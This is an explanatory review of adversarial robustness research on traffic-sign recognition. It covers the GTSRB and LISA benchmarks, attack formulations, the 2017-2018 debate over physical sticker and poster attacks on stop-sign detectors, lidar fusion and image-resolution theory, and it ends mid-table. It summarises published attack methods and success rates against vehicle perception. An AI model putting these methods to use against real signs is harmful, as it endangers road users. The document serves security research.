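# Do adversarial robustness results from small traffic-sign benchmarks carry over to high-resolution cameras, lidar and sensor fusion?

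## Sign benchmarks, adversarial attacks and vehicle sensors

Traffic-sign recognition is the task of finding road signs in camera images and identifying them. Many ordinary cars now have it. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence that at least 13 use a windscreen camera to read signs. These systems increasingly rely on deep neural networks, which are known to make errors when someone deliberately changes an input, often only slightly. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. A model's adversarial robustness is how well it keeps its accuracy under deliberately chosen changes of a stated kind and size.

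Much of the evidence on signs comes from small images already cropped to a single sign. A car has to process whole road scenes many times a second, and some cars combine camera images with lidar and radar measurements. Whether results on the cropped images carry over to a car depends on how the two settings differ and on what counts as carrying over.

### The German and American sign sets

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) began as a competition in 2011. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes how the organisers built it. They recorded about ten hours of daytime video on German roads in 2010 with a 1360 × 1024-pixel camera, and labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs. A car records the same sign many times as it drives past, so they took 30 evenly spaced images from each pass. They also excluded short passes and rare sign types,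 which left 51,840 cropped images in 43 classes. These show only about 1,700 different signs, so the set is less varied than its size suggests. The organisers also shuffled the test images, which removes information about how a sign looked a moment earlier.

The signs measure between 15 × 15 and 222 × 193 pixels. None of the competing methods could take images of varying size, so the entrants rescaled them. One team rescaled every image to 32 × 32 and discarded the colour, while the winners used 48 × 48. Sizes close to 32 × 32 have been usual since. Stallkamp and colleagues pointed out at the time that rescaling discards information in the larger images and introduces artefacts into very small ones. A 32 × 32 copy of the largest sign has about one pixel for every 42 in the original.

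Accuracy was close to 100% from the start. The winning group of neural networks classified 99.46% of the test images correctly, against 98.84% for the average human, and the public leaderboard of the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum has an entry at 99.71%. In *Detection of Traffic Signs in Real-World Images*, Houben, Stallkamp and colleagues (2013) remarked that one might regard sign classification as solved, provided that the sign had already been detected.

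The American counterpart is the *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* from the University of California, San Diego. Møgelmose (2012) had surveyed the field and found little work on US signs and a lack of public databases for them. LISA has 7,855 annotations of 47 sign types on 6,610 video frames, some in grayscale. The frames range from 640 × 480 to 1024 × 522 pixels, and the signs from 6 × 6 to 167 × 168. In *Detection of US Traffic Signs*, Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi (2015) almost doubled the dataset with high-definition footage. They also warned that a system that works well in Europe may not work in the US because the signs look so different. LISA consists of whole frames, but attack papers commonly reduce it to classifying 16 sign types.

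GTSRB and LISA probably became the standard test sets for attacks partly because the data is free and a network for 32 × 32 images trains quickly on modest hardware. Clean accuracy is also near-perfect, so a sudden drop is almost certainly due to the attack. Wang and colleagues list stop signs and speed limits as the most popular targets in this literature, and LISA includes the American stop sign. Researchers keep using both datasets because they have to test a new method on the same data as older ones to show that it is better. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) still evaluates on GTSRB and the 16-class LISA subset, and it builds its attacks on two fixed networks, gtsrb-cnn and lisa-cnn.

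### How an attack works

Let x be an image, y its correct label and f the model. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct label. An attacker looks for a change δ to the image that solves this problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Training adjusts a model to make its loss small, while an adversarial attack leaves the model unchanged and alters the image to make the loss large. Adversarial training combines the two by training the model on attacked images so that it learns to resist such attacks.

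The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how ‖δ‖ is measured. Under a per-pixel limit (the L∞ norm), no colour value may change by more than ε. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, uses 8/255 for a standard set of small colour photographs and 0.3 for handwritten digits, on a scale from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest). A total limit (the L2 norm) caps the square root of the summed squared changes, so an attacker may concentrate the whole change on a few pixels. The same per-pixel limit allows a larger total change in a larger image. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a total of about 1.7; the same per-pixel change on an image with 100 times as many pixels gives a total ten times as large.

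A patch attack, such as a sticker on a sign, is limited by area, so neither of the limits above suits it. The attacker may print anything inside the patch but may not change anything outside it. Lidar records points in space, so the natural limit is how far a point may move, in metres.

A digital attack changes the image file, while a physical attack changes the sign, the light or the scene before the sensor records it. A physical pattern has to work after printing and from different distances and angles, so attackers maximise the average loss over many simulated views of the sign rather than the loss on one image. A physical attack can also be tested digitally. In one of their attacks, MohajerAnsari and colleagues add a computed shadow to existing images of signs, though anyone could cast a real one with a piece of card. Such a test shows what a shadow of that shape would do if the camera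 recorded it as computed.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals and can calculate how each pixel affects the loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see the internals, but can try inputs and watch the outputs, or use a transfer attack, which is built on a different model in the hope that it also works on the target. Wang and colleagues regard transfer as the most realistic threat to production cars, since carmakers do not publish their models and nobody has found a general way to reconstruct them.

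The baseline results of MohajerAnsari and colleagues give an idea of how attacks transfer between networks on GTSRB. They tested ResNet-18, a common image network trained only on clean images, on attacked GTSRB images that were generated using gtsrb-cnn.

| Images shown to ResNet-18 | Correctly named |
|---|---|
| Clean | 96.0% |
| Altered by projected or natural light | 75.8% |
| Altered by a shadow | 61.4% |
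| Altered by a printed patch | 50.4% |

Attacks also differ in their goals. Every GTSRB image is cropped around a sign, and the model must assign it to one of 43 classes, so an attack can only cause a misclassification. On the road, Wang and colleagues distinguish hiding attacks, which make a real sign go undetected, from appearing attacks, which make the system report a sign that is not there. They treat stickers on a genuine sign as the practical way to hide it, and posters covering a whole sign face as the way to make a false one appear. GTSRB cannot measure either kind of attack because it does not test whether a model can tell if a sign is present.

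### From the sensor to the car's decision

An image signal processor first turns a camera's raw readings into an ordinary colour picture. A sign detector then searches the whole frame and draws a box around each sign. Some detectors do this in one step, which is fast; others first propose likely regions and then examine each one, which tends to be more accurate. The detector may name the sign itself, or it may pass the cropped box to a separate sign classifier, whose job is the only part of this process that resembles the GTSRB task. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (Ertler, Mislej and colleagues, 2019) uses a separate classifier in its baseline system, which covers 313 sign types.

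Next, a tracker links the boxes from frame to frame. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm, explains that signs are awkward to track because a stationary sign grows and shifts faster and faster in the image as the car approaches. The Qualcomm system then estimates whether something blocks the sign, whether it is readable, whether it is part of a larger sign and whether it applies to the car's own road. The result goes to the planner, the software that decides what the car does. In a simpler driver-assistance system, the result may only light up a symbol on the dashboard. Wang and colleagues also found indications of spatial memorisation in commercial systems, meaning that a detected sign stays in memory until the car has passed it.

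All these stages come between a misread frame and a wrong action by the car. Model-level metrics count wrong outputs on single frames, while system-level metrics measure what the vehicle finally reports or does. An attack can score well on one and badly on the other.

For *Zenseact Open Dataset*, Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues (2023) recorded European roads with an 8-megapixel front camera (3848 × 2168 pixels). Each frame has about 8,000 times as many pixels as a 32 × 32 crop. Lazar and colleagues (2026) used these recordings for early experiments, so 8 megapixels is a reasonable reference point for high-resolution cameras in 2025 and 2026, though not an industry average.

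Most of those pixels go into a wider view, however. The Zenseact camera covers 120 degrees, or about 32 columns per degree if the lens spreads its pixels evenly. At that density, a motorway speed sign 90 cm wide would be roughly 55 pixels wide at 30 m. According to Linköping University, the same sign at the same distance covers about 50 pixels with a 1.3-megapixel camera and a 41-degree lens. Lazar and colleagues report that a sign at 200 m may occupy as little as 10 × 10 pixels, which is smaller than the smallest sign in GTSRB. A high-resolution camera therefore does not guarantee a high-resolution image of a sign, and whether extra pixels help the attacker or the defender is a separate question.

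Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. It produces a cloud of points, each with a position in metres and a brightness. The lidars on the Zenseact cars collect about 254,000 points per scan, ten times a second, at ranges up to 245 m. Signs have retroreflective coatings that send back a strong signal, but they are small, and Lazar and colleagues report only a handful of returns from a sign more than 100 m away. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. It works well in fog and darkness, but its resolution is far too coarse to show the printing on a sign. Each kind of sensor data is called a modality. Sensor fusion combines modalities early by merging the inputs, midway by merging the features that networks extract from them, or late by merging results near the output. Qualcomm's sign detector merges camera and lidar midway.

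### How the datasets compare

The table compares GTSRB and LISA with five datasets of whole road scenes. Houben and colleagues built one of them, the German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark (GTSDB), as a companion to GTSRB. The other four are the Chinese Tsinghua-Tencent 100K (TT100K), Qualcomm's internal dataset, and the datasets from Zenseact and the street-level photo platform Mapillary.

| Dataset | Size | Region | Images | Lidar |
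|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 51,840 images, 43 classes | Germany | Single cropped signs, 15 × 15 to 222 × 193 pixels | No |
| LISA | 6,610 frames, 7,855 signs | United States | Video frames, up to 1024 × 522 pixels | No |
| GTSDB | 900 images, 1,206 signs | Around Bochum, Germany | Whole scenes, 1360 × 800 pixels | No |
| TT100K | 100,000 images, about 26,000 signs | China | Whole street scenes | No |
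| Mapillary | 100,000 images, about 325,000 public sign labels | Worldwide | Whole street scenes, many different cameras | No |
| Zenseact Open Dataset | 100,000 frames, 446,000 signs | 14 European countries | Whole scenes, 3848 × 2168 pixels | Yes |
| Qualcomm (internal) | 142 million annotated objects | More than 60 countries | Whole scenes | Yes |

Ertler and colleagues note that only 10,000 of the TT100K images contain a sign. Both they and Lazar and colleagues list 852 signs for GTSDB rather than 1,206; Ertler and colleagues count only public annotations. The Mapillary set grew slightly, to 105,000 images and 400 classes in the version that Ertler and colleagues published in 2020. Qualcomm's collection has more than 300 times as many labels as Zenseact's, but it is private, so outsiders cannot rerun an attack on it.

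Only two of the seven datasets include lidar, and neither is among the two that attack papers use most. The larger datasets are also harder to classify even without an attack. When Alibeigi and colleagues trained a standard classifier on Zenseact's signs, it reached 93.4% accuracy on the ten most common classes and 65.4% on the ten rarest, excluding classes with almost no examples. Some of the errors measured under attack on such data would therefore occur without the attack.

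### Four meanings of "carry over"

People who disagree about whether benchmark results carry over to vehicles are sometimes talking about different claims. At least four are in play:

- The vulnerability carries over if some change within a stated budget fools the system in the new setting, whatever method finds it.
- An attack carries over if a particular method, or a particular printed pattern, that works on the benchmark also works in the new setting.
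- A success rate carries over if the attack works there about as often as it did on the benchmark.
- A defence or ranking carries over if the defence that helped on the benchmark also helps there, or if the models that held up best are still the ones that hold up best.

One well-documented successful attack is enough to establish that a given car has the vulnerability. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the car lacks it, because a stronger attack might have worked. A transfer attack may also fail only because the attacker's stand-in model was a poor match for the target.

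Success rates carry over least reliably because different settings count different things. On GTSRB, the rate is the share of cropped images. In a detector, it may be the share of video frames. In a car, a more useful measure is the share of approaches to a sign in which the system ended up wrong. Two rates of 60% can therefore describe quite different dangers, and a fall from 90% to 10% may come from a change in the definition of success.

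Rankings are largely independent of the other three. Every attack could work half as often in a car without changing the order of the defences, or the order could reverse while the rates held. The order can also change within a single benchmark. MohajerAnsari and colleagues tried a simple defence that compresses each image as a JPEG before classification to remove fine adversarial detail. Against printed patches on GTSRB, it raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 by 8.7 percentage points but lowered that of Swin-T, a newer type of network, by 9.0.

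## Three views on whether benchmark results carry over

Researchers disagree about whether attacks on small sign images would also work against cars. Some think the benchmarks show a general weakness of learned vision that larger systems share. Others think the benchmarks overstate the danger, because distance, motion, detection and the design of the whole vehicle defeat most attacks. One could also argue that the benchmarks are less relevant to cars with lidar and radar, since a printed pattern doesn't change a sign's shape or distance.

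### The weakness persists

The case for persistence has three premises:

1. Sign detectors learn in the same way as sign classifiers, so an attacker who has the model can raise its loss by the same calculation.
2. Distance, angle, light and printing errors vary within known ranges, so an attacker can simulate them and look for one pattern that works across the whole range.
3. When a pattern fails, this shows only that the pattern was not good enough.

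The conclusion is that people should expect a larger system to be vulnerable until serious attempts to attack it have failed.

The second premise carries most of the weight, and the main evidence for it comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for an altered image x′ that solves this problem:

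maximise E[log P(y′ | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))] over x′

Here t is a random change in viewing conditions, such as a rotation or a change of lighting, and E is the average over these changes. P(y′ | t(x′)) is the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen wrong label y′. The function d measures how different the altered image x′ looks from the original x, and λ is the weight of the penalty for that difference.

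Athalye and colleagues applied the method to a 3D-printed turtle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, a standard image classifier labeled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice. They also found that making the attack work across a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object, which makes the change easier to see.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* that "future defenses should not rely on physical sources of noise as protection". The view is still current. Yan and Yin (2025) review a decade of research in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* and call adversarial examples "a huge risk" for AI in automated driving.

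This argument is about whether the vulnerability carries over, so it could be right even if a particular sticker fails on a car or the success rate on the road differs from the benchmark's.

### The danger is overstated

The sceptical case starts from what a pattern on a real sign would have to survive:

1. A car records a sign many times as it approaches and can go by the majority of frames, so a pattern has to work at most distances and angles.
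2. A detector has to find the sign itself and places its box imprecisely, so the pattern reaches the naming step shifted and rescaled.
3. A pattern bold enough to survive both is large and conspicuous.
4. An attacker who doesn't mind a conspicuous change has easier options, and a car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

On this view, a high success rate on cropped images says little about the danger on the road.

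Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) stated an early version of the first premise in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They wrote that adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could build a pattern that works under most viewing conditions, but they left open whether anyone could build one.

The fourth premise comes from *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Adversarial stickers take effort and expertise, while anyone can cover a stop sign with a bag or knock it over. Signs also blow down in the wind and are missing from some junctions that should have them. Designers therefore already need control systems that handle sign-detection errors safely. This argument would hold even if every attack on a detector worked, because it concerns how much the attacks add to existing risks.

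One reply is that people notice a bag over a sign and take it off, whereas Eykholt and colleagues made their stickers look like graffiti, which most people ignore. A fallen sign also affects human drivers, who might report it. How much this difference matters depends on how inconspicuous a working pattern can be, and the two sides disagreed about that too.

### Other sensors change the question

Another view is that an attack's success rate on images alone would not predict how often a system fails when it combines the camera with lidar or radar. Ink or vinyl changes the colours that a camera records, but the sign is still a flat plate with the same outline, height and distance, which lidar measures. If the camera stops reporting a sign where the lidar still records a plate on a pole, the system has a reason to distrust the camera.

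The argument is strongest for attacks that hide a sign and for pictures of a sign on a surface of the wrong shape. It is much weaker when the attacker wants to turn one speed limit into another, because both signs have the same outline. A sticker over the retroreflective coating might change the brightness of the lidar returns, but detecting that change is different from reading the sign.

Two further assumptions are open to challenge. The first is that the vehicle uses its other sensors to check the camera. Many cars that read signs have no lidar and cannot do this. The second is that the attacker uses only printed changes. In a 2018 paper on attacking detectors, Eykholt and colleagues themselves suggested fixing attachments to the edges of a sign to change its apparent shape. Experiments are needed to determine whether lidar is independent enough of the camera to catch such an attack, and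 whether fusion makes good use of the lidar data.

### The dispute begins, July to October 2017

The persistence and sceptical views took shape in an exchange about cameras only. It began in July 2017, when Lu and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested whether altered stop signs still caused errors when the camera moved. They mainly tested YOLO, a one-step detector already trained on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object, including stop signs.

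They photographed real stop signs from a car, cropped the photos and altered copies with three standard attacks. They then printed the altered and unaltered versions on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. Because the prints were small, these distances corresponded to a few metres from a full-sized sign. At 0.5 m, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered prints but only 29% of those altered by an iterative attack, which builds up the change in small steps. At 1.5 m the rates were 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect at that distance.

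These figures are weaker support than they look. YOLO already missed 72% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 m, which left little room for an attack to show an effect. Also, one set of prints became more effective with distance. These had coarser patterns, which the researchers had designed against a classifier trained on GTSRB and some American stop signs. With the simplest of the three attacks, detection fell from 47% at 0.5 m to 7% at 1.5 m, while the rate for the matching unaltered prints fell from 67% to 30%. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that a pattern may work best at a particular distance.

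They also fixed printed signs, smaller than real ones, to an actual stop sign and drove a car towards them, recording two frames a second. They gave no success rate, but reported that the detector rarely got an altered sign wrong. In one case it detected a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in the rest, so a majority vote over the frames would have given the right answer.

OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) challenged "a claim from last week" that self-driving cars would be hard to trick. It presented images that fooled a classifier at many scales and angles, but conceded that ordinary adversarial images fail when the view changes. Lu and colleagues later replied that the image built to withstand changes of both scale and orientation had visible artefacts, and that few people would think it was unaltered.

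The best-known attack on real signs is Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). Eykholt and colleagues developed it against two classifiers, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, which identified signs in 32 × 32 crops. LISA-CNN covered 17 American sign types and was 91% accurate. GTSRB-CNN reached 95.7% after the researchers replaced the German stop signs in its data with American ones. RP2 averages over both simulated changes and photographs of the sign taken from real distances and angles, and it confines the alteration to the sign.

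For the laboratory tests, they photographed each sign from 15 positions, 1.5 to 12 m away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the drive-by tests, they started filming about 75 m away, drove at up to 32 km/h and classified every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier output the wrong label they had chosen, a speed limit of 45 for LISA-CNN and 80 for GTSRB-CNN.

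| Change to a stop sign | Classifier | Laboratory success | Drive-by success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | Not given |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

Each laboratory rate comes from only 15 photographs. The researchers also cropped every image by hand so that the sign was in the same position as when they designed the pattern. In a later test of the black and white stickers with less exact crops, LISA-CNN gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer in 70% of cases and any wrong answer in 90%. For GTSRB-CNN, the rates were 60% and 100%. Careful cropping therefore helped the attacker choose the error, but the classifiers still made errors without it.

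In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, which focused on the cropping. They ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN (which proposes regions first), on the RP2 photographs and videos, with full-resolution copies that the RP2 team had supplied. Both detected every altered sign in the photographs, and in the videos they detected altered signs about as well as real ones. The group again reported no rates, and wrote that the effects were so strong that significance testing was pointless.

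Lu and colleagues offered several explanations. Cropping tightly around a sign and resizing the crop removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the RP2 tests had not shown that the pattern still works when they change. Fooling a classifier may also take fewer altered pixels in a low-resolution crop. YOLO's input was 448 × 448 pixels, and it based each prediction on at least 64 × 64 pixels, four times as many as in a 32 × 32 crop. Its boxes were imprecise, and it also used the area around a sign.

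Lu and colleagues also argued that if a pattern works from every distance and angle, the network's errors must vary systematically with viewpoint, and they saw no reason why training should produce this. They thought it simpler to suppose that cropping had removed the changes in viewpoint. The turtle made by Athalye and colleagues answers this objection for classifiers, because it kept its effect through large changes of viewpoint. For detectors, Lu and colleagues stated that there was "currently no evidence that such patterns exist", but they denied that detectors were necessarily immune.

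They had run a hard transfer test, because the RP2 team had designed its signs against small sign classifiers, and the detectors differed in structure and training data. The result is good evidence that those printed signs did not carry over, but much weaker evidence about signs designed against a detector from the start. The RP2 team replied that detectors had been outside the scope of its paper, and began working on them.

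### Attacks on detectors, December 2017 to July 2018

Both groups published attacks on detectors in December 2017. In *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) reported stickers that worked against YOLO v2, a newer version of YOLO. In their video, the detector found the stop sign only when the camera was close. They thought this would probably be too late for a car to brake safely. The note did not include success rates or the full method.

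*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) describes the sceptics' own attack. They designed patterns using frames from 12 videos of approaches to stop signs and tested them on other videos. When they added the patterns to the video files, Faster R-CNN almost always failed to detect the sign. The patterns were much less effective when printed and fixed to a real sign. Faster R-CNN still detected signs with the three printed patterns in 65%, 43% and 37% of frames, compared with 58%, 48% and 74% for an ordinary stop sign nearby. Only the third and most extreme pattern clearly reduced detection, and even that comparison is rough because the ordinary signs were smaller than the altered ones.

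Patterns confined to part of the sign, as stickers would be, fooled detectors only occasionally. Lu and colleagues no longer claimed that nobody could fool a detector, but they still held that doing so takes a large and obvious change. They suggested that the step where a detector places its boxes "acts as a form of natural defense".

In *ShapeShifter* (April 2018), Chen, Cornelius and colleagues objected that the one successful sign from Lu's group stood out so poorly from its background that even people would have trouble seeing it. Lu's group had already named the sign's low contrast with a tree as a possible reason for its success. Chen and colleagues applied expectation over transformation to Faster R-CNN, simultaneously attacking all the regions it proposed. They altered only the red part of the sign and left the lettering white so that people could still read it.

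In the laboratory, researchers photographed three strongly altered stop signs from 15 positions, 1.5 to 12 m away. The detector failed to report a stop sign, or gave another object a higher score, in 93%, 93% and 73% of the photographs. With fainter alterations, this happened in only 13% to 53%, which fits the sceptics' premise that a pattern has to be conspicuous to work.

For the drive-by tests, the researchers placed each strong version of the altered sign beside a real stop sign in a car park and recorded 4K video while driving towards them from about 60 m away at 8 to 24 km/h. Over the three drives, the detector correctly identified the altered sign in one of 1,217 frames and the real sign in all of them, so a majority vote across frames would not have helped.

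However, the attackers had full access to the detector, and their patterns transferred badly to others. Six of seven other detectors still found a stop sign in all 15 laboratory photographs of the pattern designed to cause any error. The other two patterns did better against some models. Chen and colleagues also acknowledged that a person would probably notice the changes, and that many real systems probably do not use an off-the-shelf detector like theirs.

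The RP2 team published its full results in July, in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). The team had found that its patterns stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the frame. YOLO v2 divides the frame into a 19 × 19 grid and makes predictions for every cell, so a pattern has to work wherever the sign appears. The team therefore placed and rotated the sign at random while searching for a pattern, and minimised the highest stop-sign score anywhere in the frame. The test videos began about 9 m from the sign and ran until it left the frame. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector reported no stop sign.

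| Detector and pattern | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLO v2, two stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, same poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, same stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The sticker result against YOLO v2 contradicts the finding of Lu and colleagues that localised patterns mostly fail, at least for an attacker with full access and a camera within 9 m. The Faster R-CNN rows are transfer attacks, for which the outdoor rates fall sharply. Those rates may still overstate the attack's success, because this version of Faster R-CNN reported an object only at 80% confidence or higher, whereas Chen and colleagues counted detections from 30%.

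The same paper describes a first attempt at an appearing attack. Stickers on a wall and a cupboard, filmed from within 3 m, made YOLO v2 detect nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

Eykholt and colleagues agreed with their critics on some points. The patterns failed when distance, poor light or a sharp angle left only the sign's shape, main colour and lettering visible. The team had yet to run tests from moving vehicles, and called the effect on a complete control system "an important open question".

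By mid-2018, both groups had shown that a physical pattern can defeat a detector. They had not settled how visible the pattern must be, how well it transfers or how a car would respond. Later work examined the car's response. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that tracking objects across frames makes an attack harder but does not stop a carefully designed one, and Wang and colleagues have since tested attacks on production cars. The small classifiers also stayed in use, and *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023), a survey, describes LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN as standard models for attack studies.

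### Where the views part

| Point in dispute | Observation | View it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and motion | One printed pattern defeats a car's own detector in most frames of an approach at normal road speed | The weakness persists |
| Transfer | Patterns designed on public models rarely work on the detectors that carmakers use | The danger is overstated |
| Visibility | Every pattern that works on the road is obvious enough for passers-by to report it | The danger is overstated |
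| Vehicle behaviour | A car misses a sign for a whole approach because of stickers that people ignore | The weakness persists |
| Lidar and radar | A car with lidar keeps reporting a sign after a printed pattern has hidden it from the camera | Other sensors change the question |
| Sensor fusion | A printed pattern defeats camera and lidar together about as often as the camera alone | The weakness persists |

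## Whether more pixels make a sign easier or harder to attack

Lu and colleagues suspected that small crops are easier to attack than large ones because fewer pixels have to change. Under the best-known theory of adversarial examples, larger images should be easier to attack, because each extra pixel gives the attacker another value to adjust and many tiny adjustments can add up to a large error. Experiments have supported both views, mostly because researchers limit the attacker in different ways, train their networks differently and resize images at different points.

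### How small changes add up

The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each of the n colour values in an image x by a weight and adds up the results. It then chooses between two labels according to whether the total, w·x, is positive or negative. If an attacker may change every value by up to ε, the best attack raises the values with positive weights by ε and lowers those with negative weights by ε. The score then moves by

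ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases its "linear explanation" on this sum, which can grow with the number of values in the image while the per-pixel limit stays the same. Suppose a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 weights, each 0.01 in size, and ε is 8/255. The best attack moves the score by 0.96, whereas random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.02. With weights of the same size on a 400 × 400 image, the best attack would move the score by about 150 and random changes by about 0.2.

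For a linear classifier under a total (L2) limit, the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary has size |w·x| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the summed squared weights. A change that alters the correct answer doesn't count as adversarial. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that, for linear classifiers, an adversarial example exists whenever the image is closer to the model's boundary than to the true boundary.

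This argument depends heavily on the weights staying the same size. If a camera with twice the resolution merely turns each pixel into four identical ones, a classifier can divide its weights by four and keep its scores the same. The sum of the absolute weights is then unchanged, so a per-pixel attack is exactly as strong as before. But ‖w‖ has halved, so an attacker with a limit on the total change needs twice the budget. Extra pixels therefore help the per-pixel attacker only if the classifier responds to fine detail that the smaller image could not hold.

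Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. In 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* described this explanation as generally accepted and offered a rival one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly, by finding where a network switches from one linear rule to another along a line between two images. The line from a normal image to its adversarial version crossed many switches, significantly more than a line in a random direction. The sum is still a useful guide to why image size might matter, but it doesn't explain how deep networks fail.

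### A proof that assumes images are spread out

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result for any classifier, linear or not. They treated an image with n values between 0 and 1 as a point in an n-dimensional cube, and assumed that the classifier gives less than half of the cube's volume to the correct class. A random image from that class is then either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within a total distance ε, with a probability of at least

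1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the class's highest probability density, which measures how tightly its images cluster at their densest point. The proof relies on concentration of measure, which means that in a high-dimensional cube, almost every point is close to any region that fills at least half the volume.

If a class were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1, and a total change of 1 would be enough for at least 99.3% of its images. That is a typical change of 4.6/255 per colour value in a 32 × 32 colour image, and 0.4/255 in a 400 × 400 one. As long as U stays below some fixed limit as images grow, the typical change needed per colour value approaches zero.

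But a class spread evenly over the cube would consist almost entirely of random static. Photographs of stop signs resemble one another and occupy a tiny part of the cube, so their density there is very high. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects that proofs of this type fail if natural images all lie deep inside their region, far from its boundary.

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured how tightly real images cluster. They fitted a box around the images in each class, aligned it with the directions in which those images vary, and expressed its volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of values in an image. In a dataset of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. It also rose in their two other datasets, so U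 grows at least exponentially with n.

U is at least e^(λn), so the bound is useful only if πγ is larger than about λ, where γ = ε²/n is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per colour value. With λ at 0.80, γ would have to be about 0.25, which means changing a typical colour value by half of the full brightness range. The attacks of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues typically needed a γ between 0.000001 and 0.0001. At that size, the lower bound on the probability is negative and therefore gives no information.

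The estimates of λ are rough. A box has no volume unless there are more images than dimensions, so the researchers generated rotated, cropped and compressed copies until each class had at least 30,000 images. Even so, λ would have to be thousands of times smaller for the bound to be informative.

This doesn't show that robust classifiers exist. A robust classifier requires tight clustering, according to a 2023 theorem by Pal, Sulam and Vidal that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use. But the classes must also be far enough apart, which is generally impossible to check for real photographs.

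### The same pictures at four sizes

Since the theory was inconclusive, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran an experiment. They took large images and shrank them to 64 × 64, 128 × 128, 256 × 256 and 400 × 400 pixels, so that the subject stayed the same while the number of values changed. They used three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes.
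- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the task is to name which of 10 image generators made each one.

For each dataset and size, they trained four network designs: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a classifier built on CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text. They trained each design in four ways: with no defence, with JPEG compression, with a denoiser and with adversarial training. They trained and tested each network at a single size, which made 64 networks per dataset and 192 in total.

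The white-box attack changed each image in small steps until the network gave a wrong answer, which gives an estimate of the smallest change needed. The researchers attacked only images that the network had classified correctly, and recorded the MSE that was enough to make it misclassify 90% of them.

As images grew from 64 to 400 pixels, the mean squared error (MSE) needed to fool the most robust network at each size fell about 6-fold on Food-30, 15-fold on VegSeed and more than 20-fold on ResynthDB. Forcing one particular wrong label, as an attacker would to turn one speed limit into another, took on average two to four times the MSE of causing any misclassification, but it also became easier as the images grew.

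MSE is an average, however, so a larger image can have a smaller MSE but a larger total change, as happens with the undefended CLIP-based network on VegSeed. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published errors.

| Image width | Colour values | MSE that fools 90% | Typical change per value | Total (L2) change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 12,288 | 0.00000174 | 0.34/255 | 0.15 |
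| 128 pixels | 49,152 | 0.000000902 | 0.24/255 | 0.21 |
| 256 pixels | 196,608 | 0.000000366 | 0.15/255 | 0.27 |
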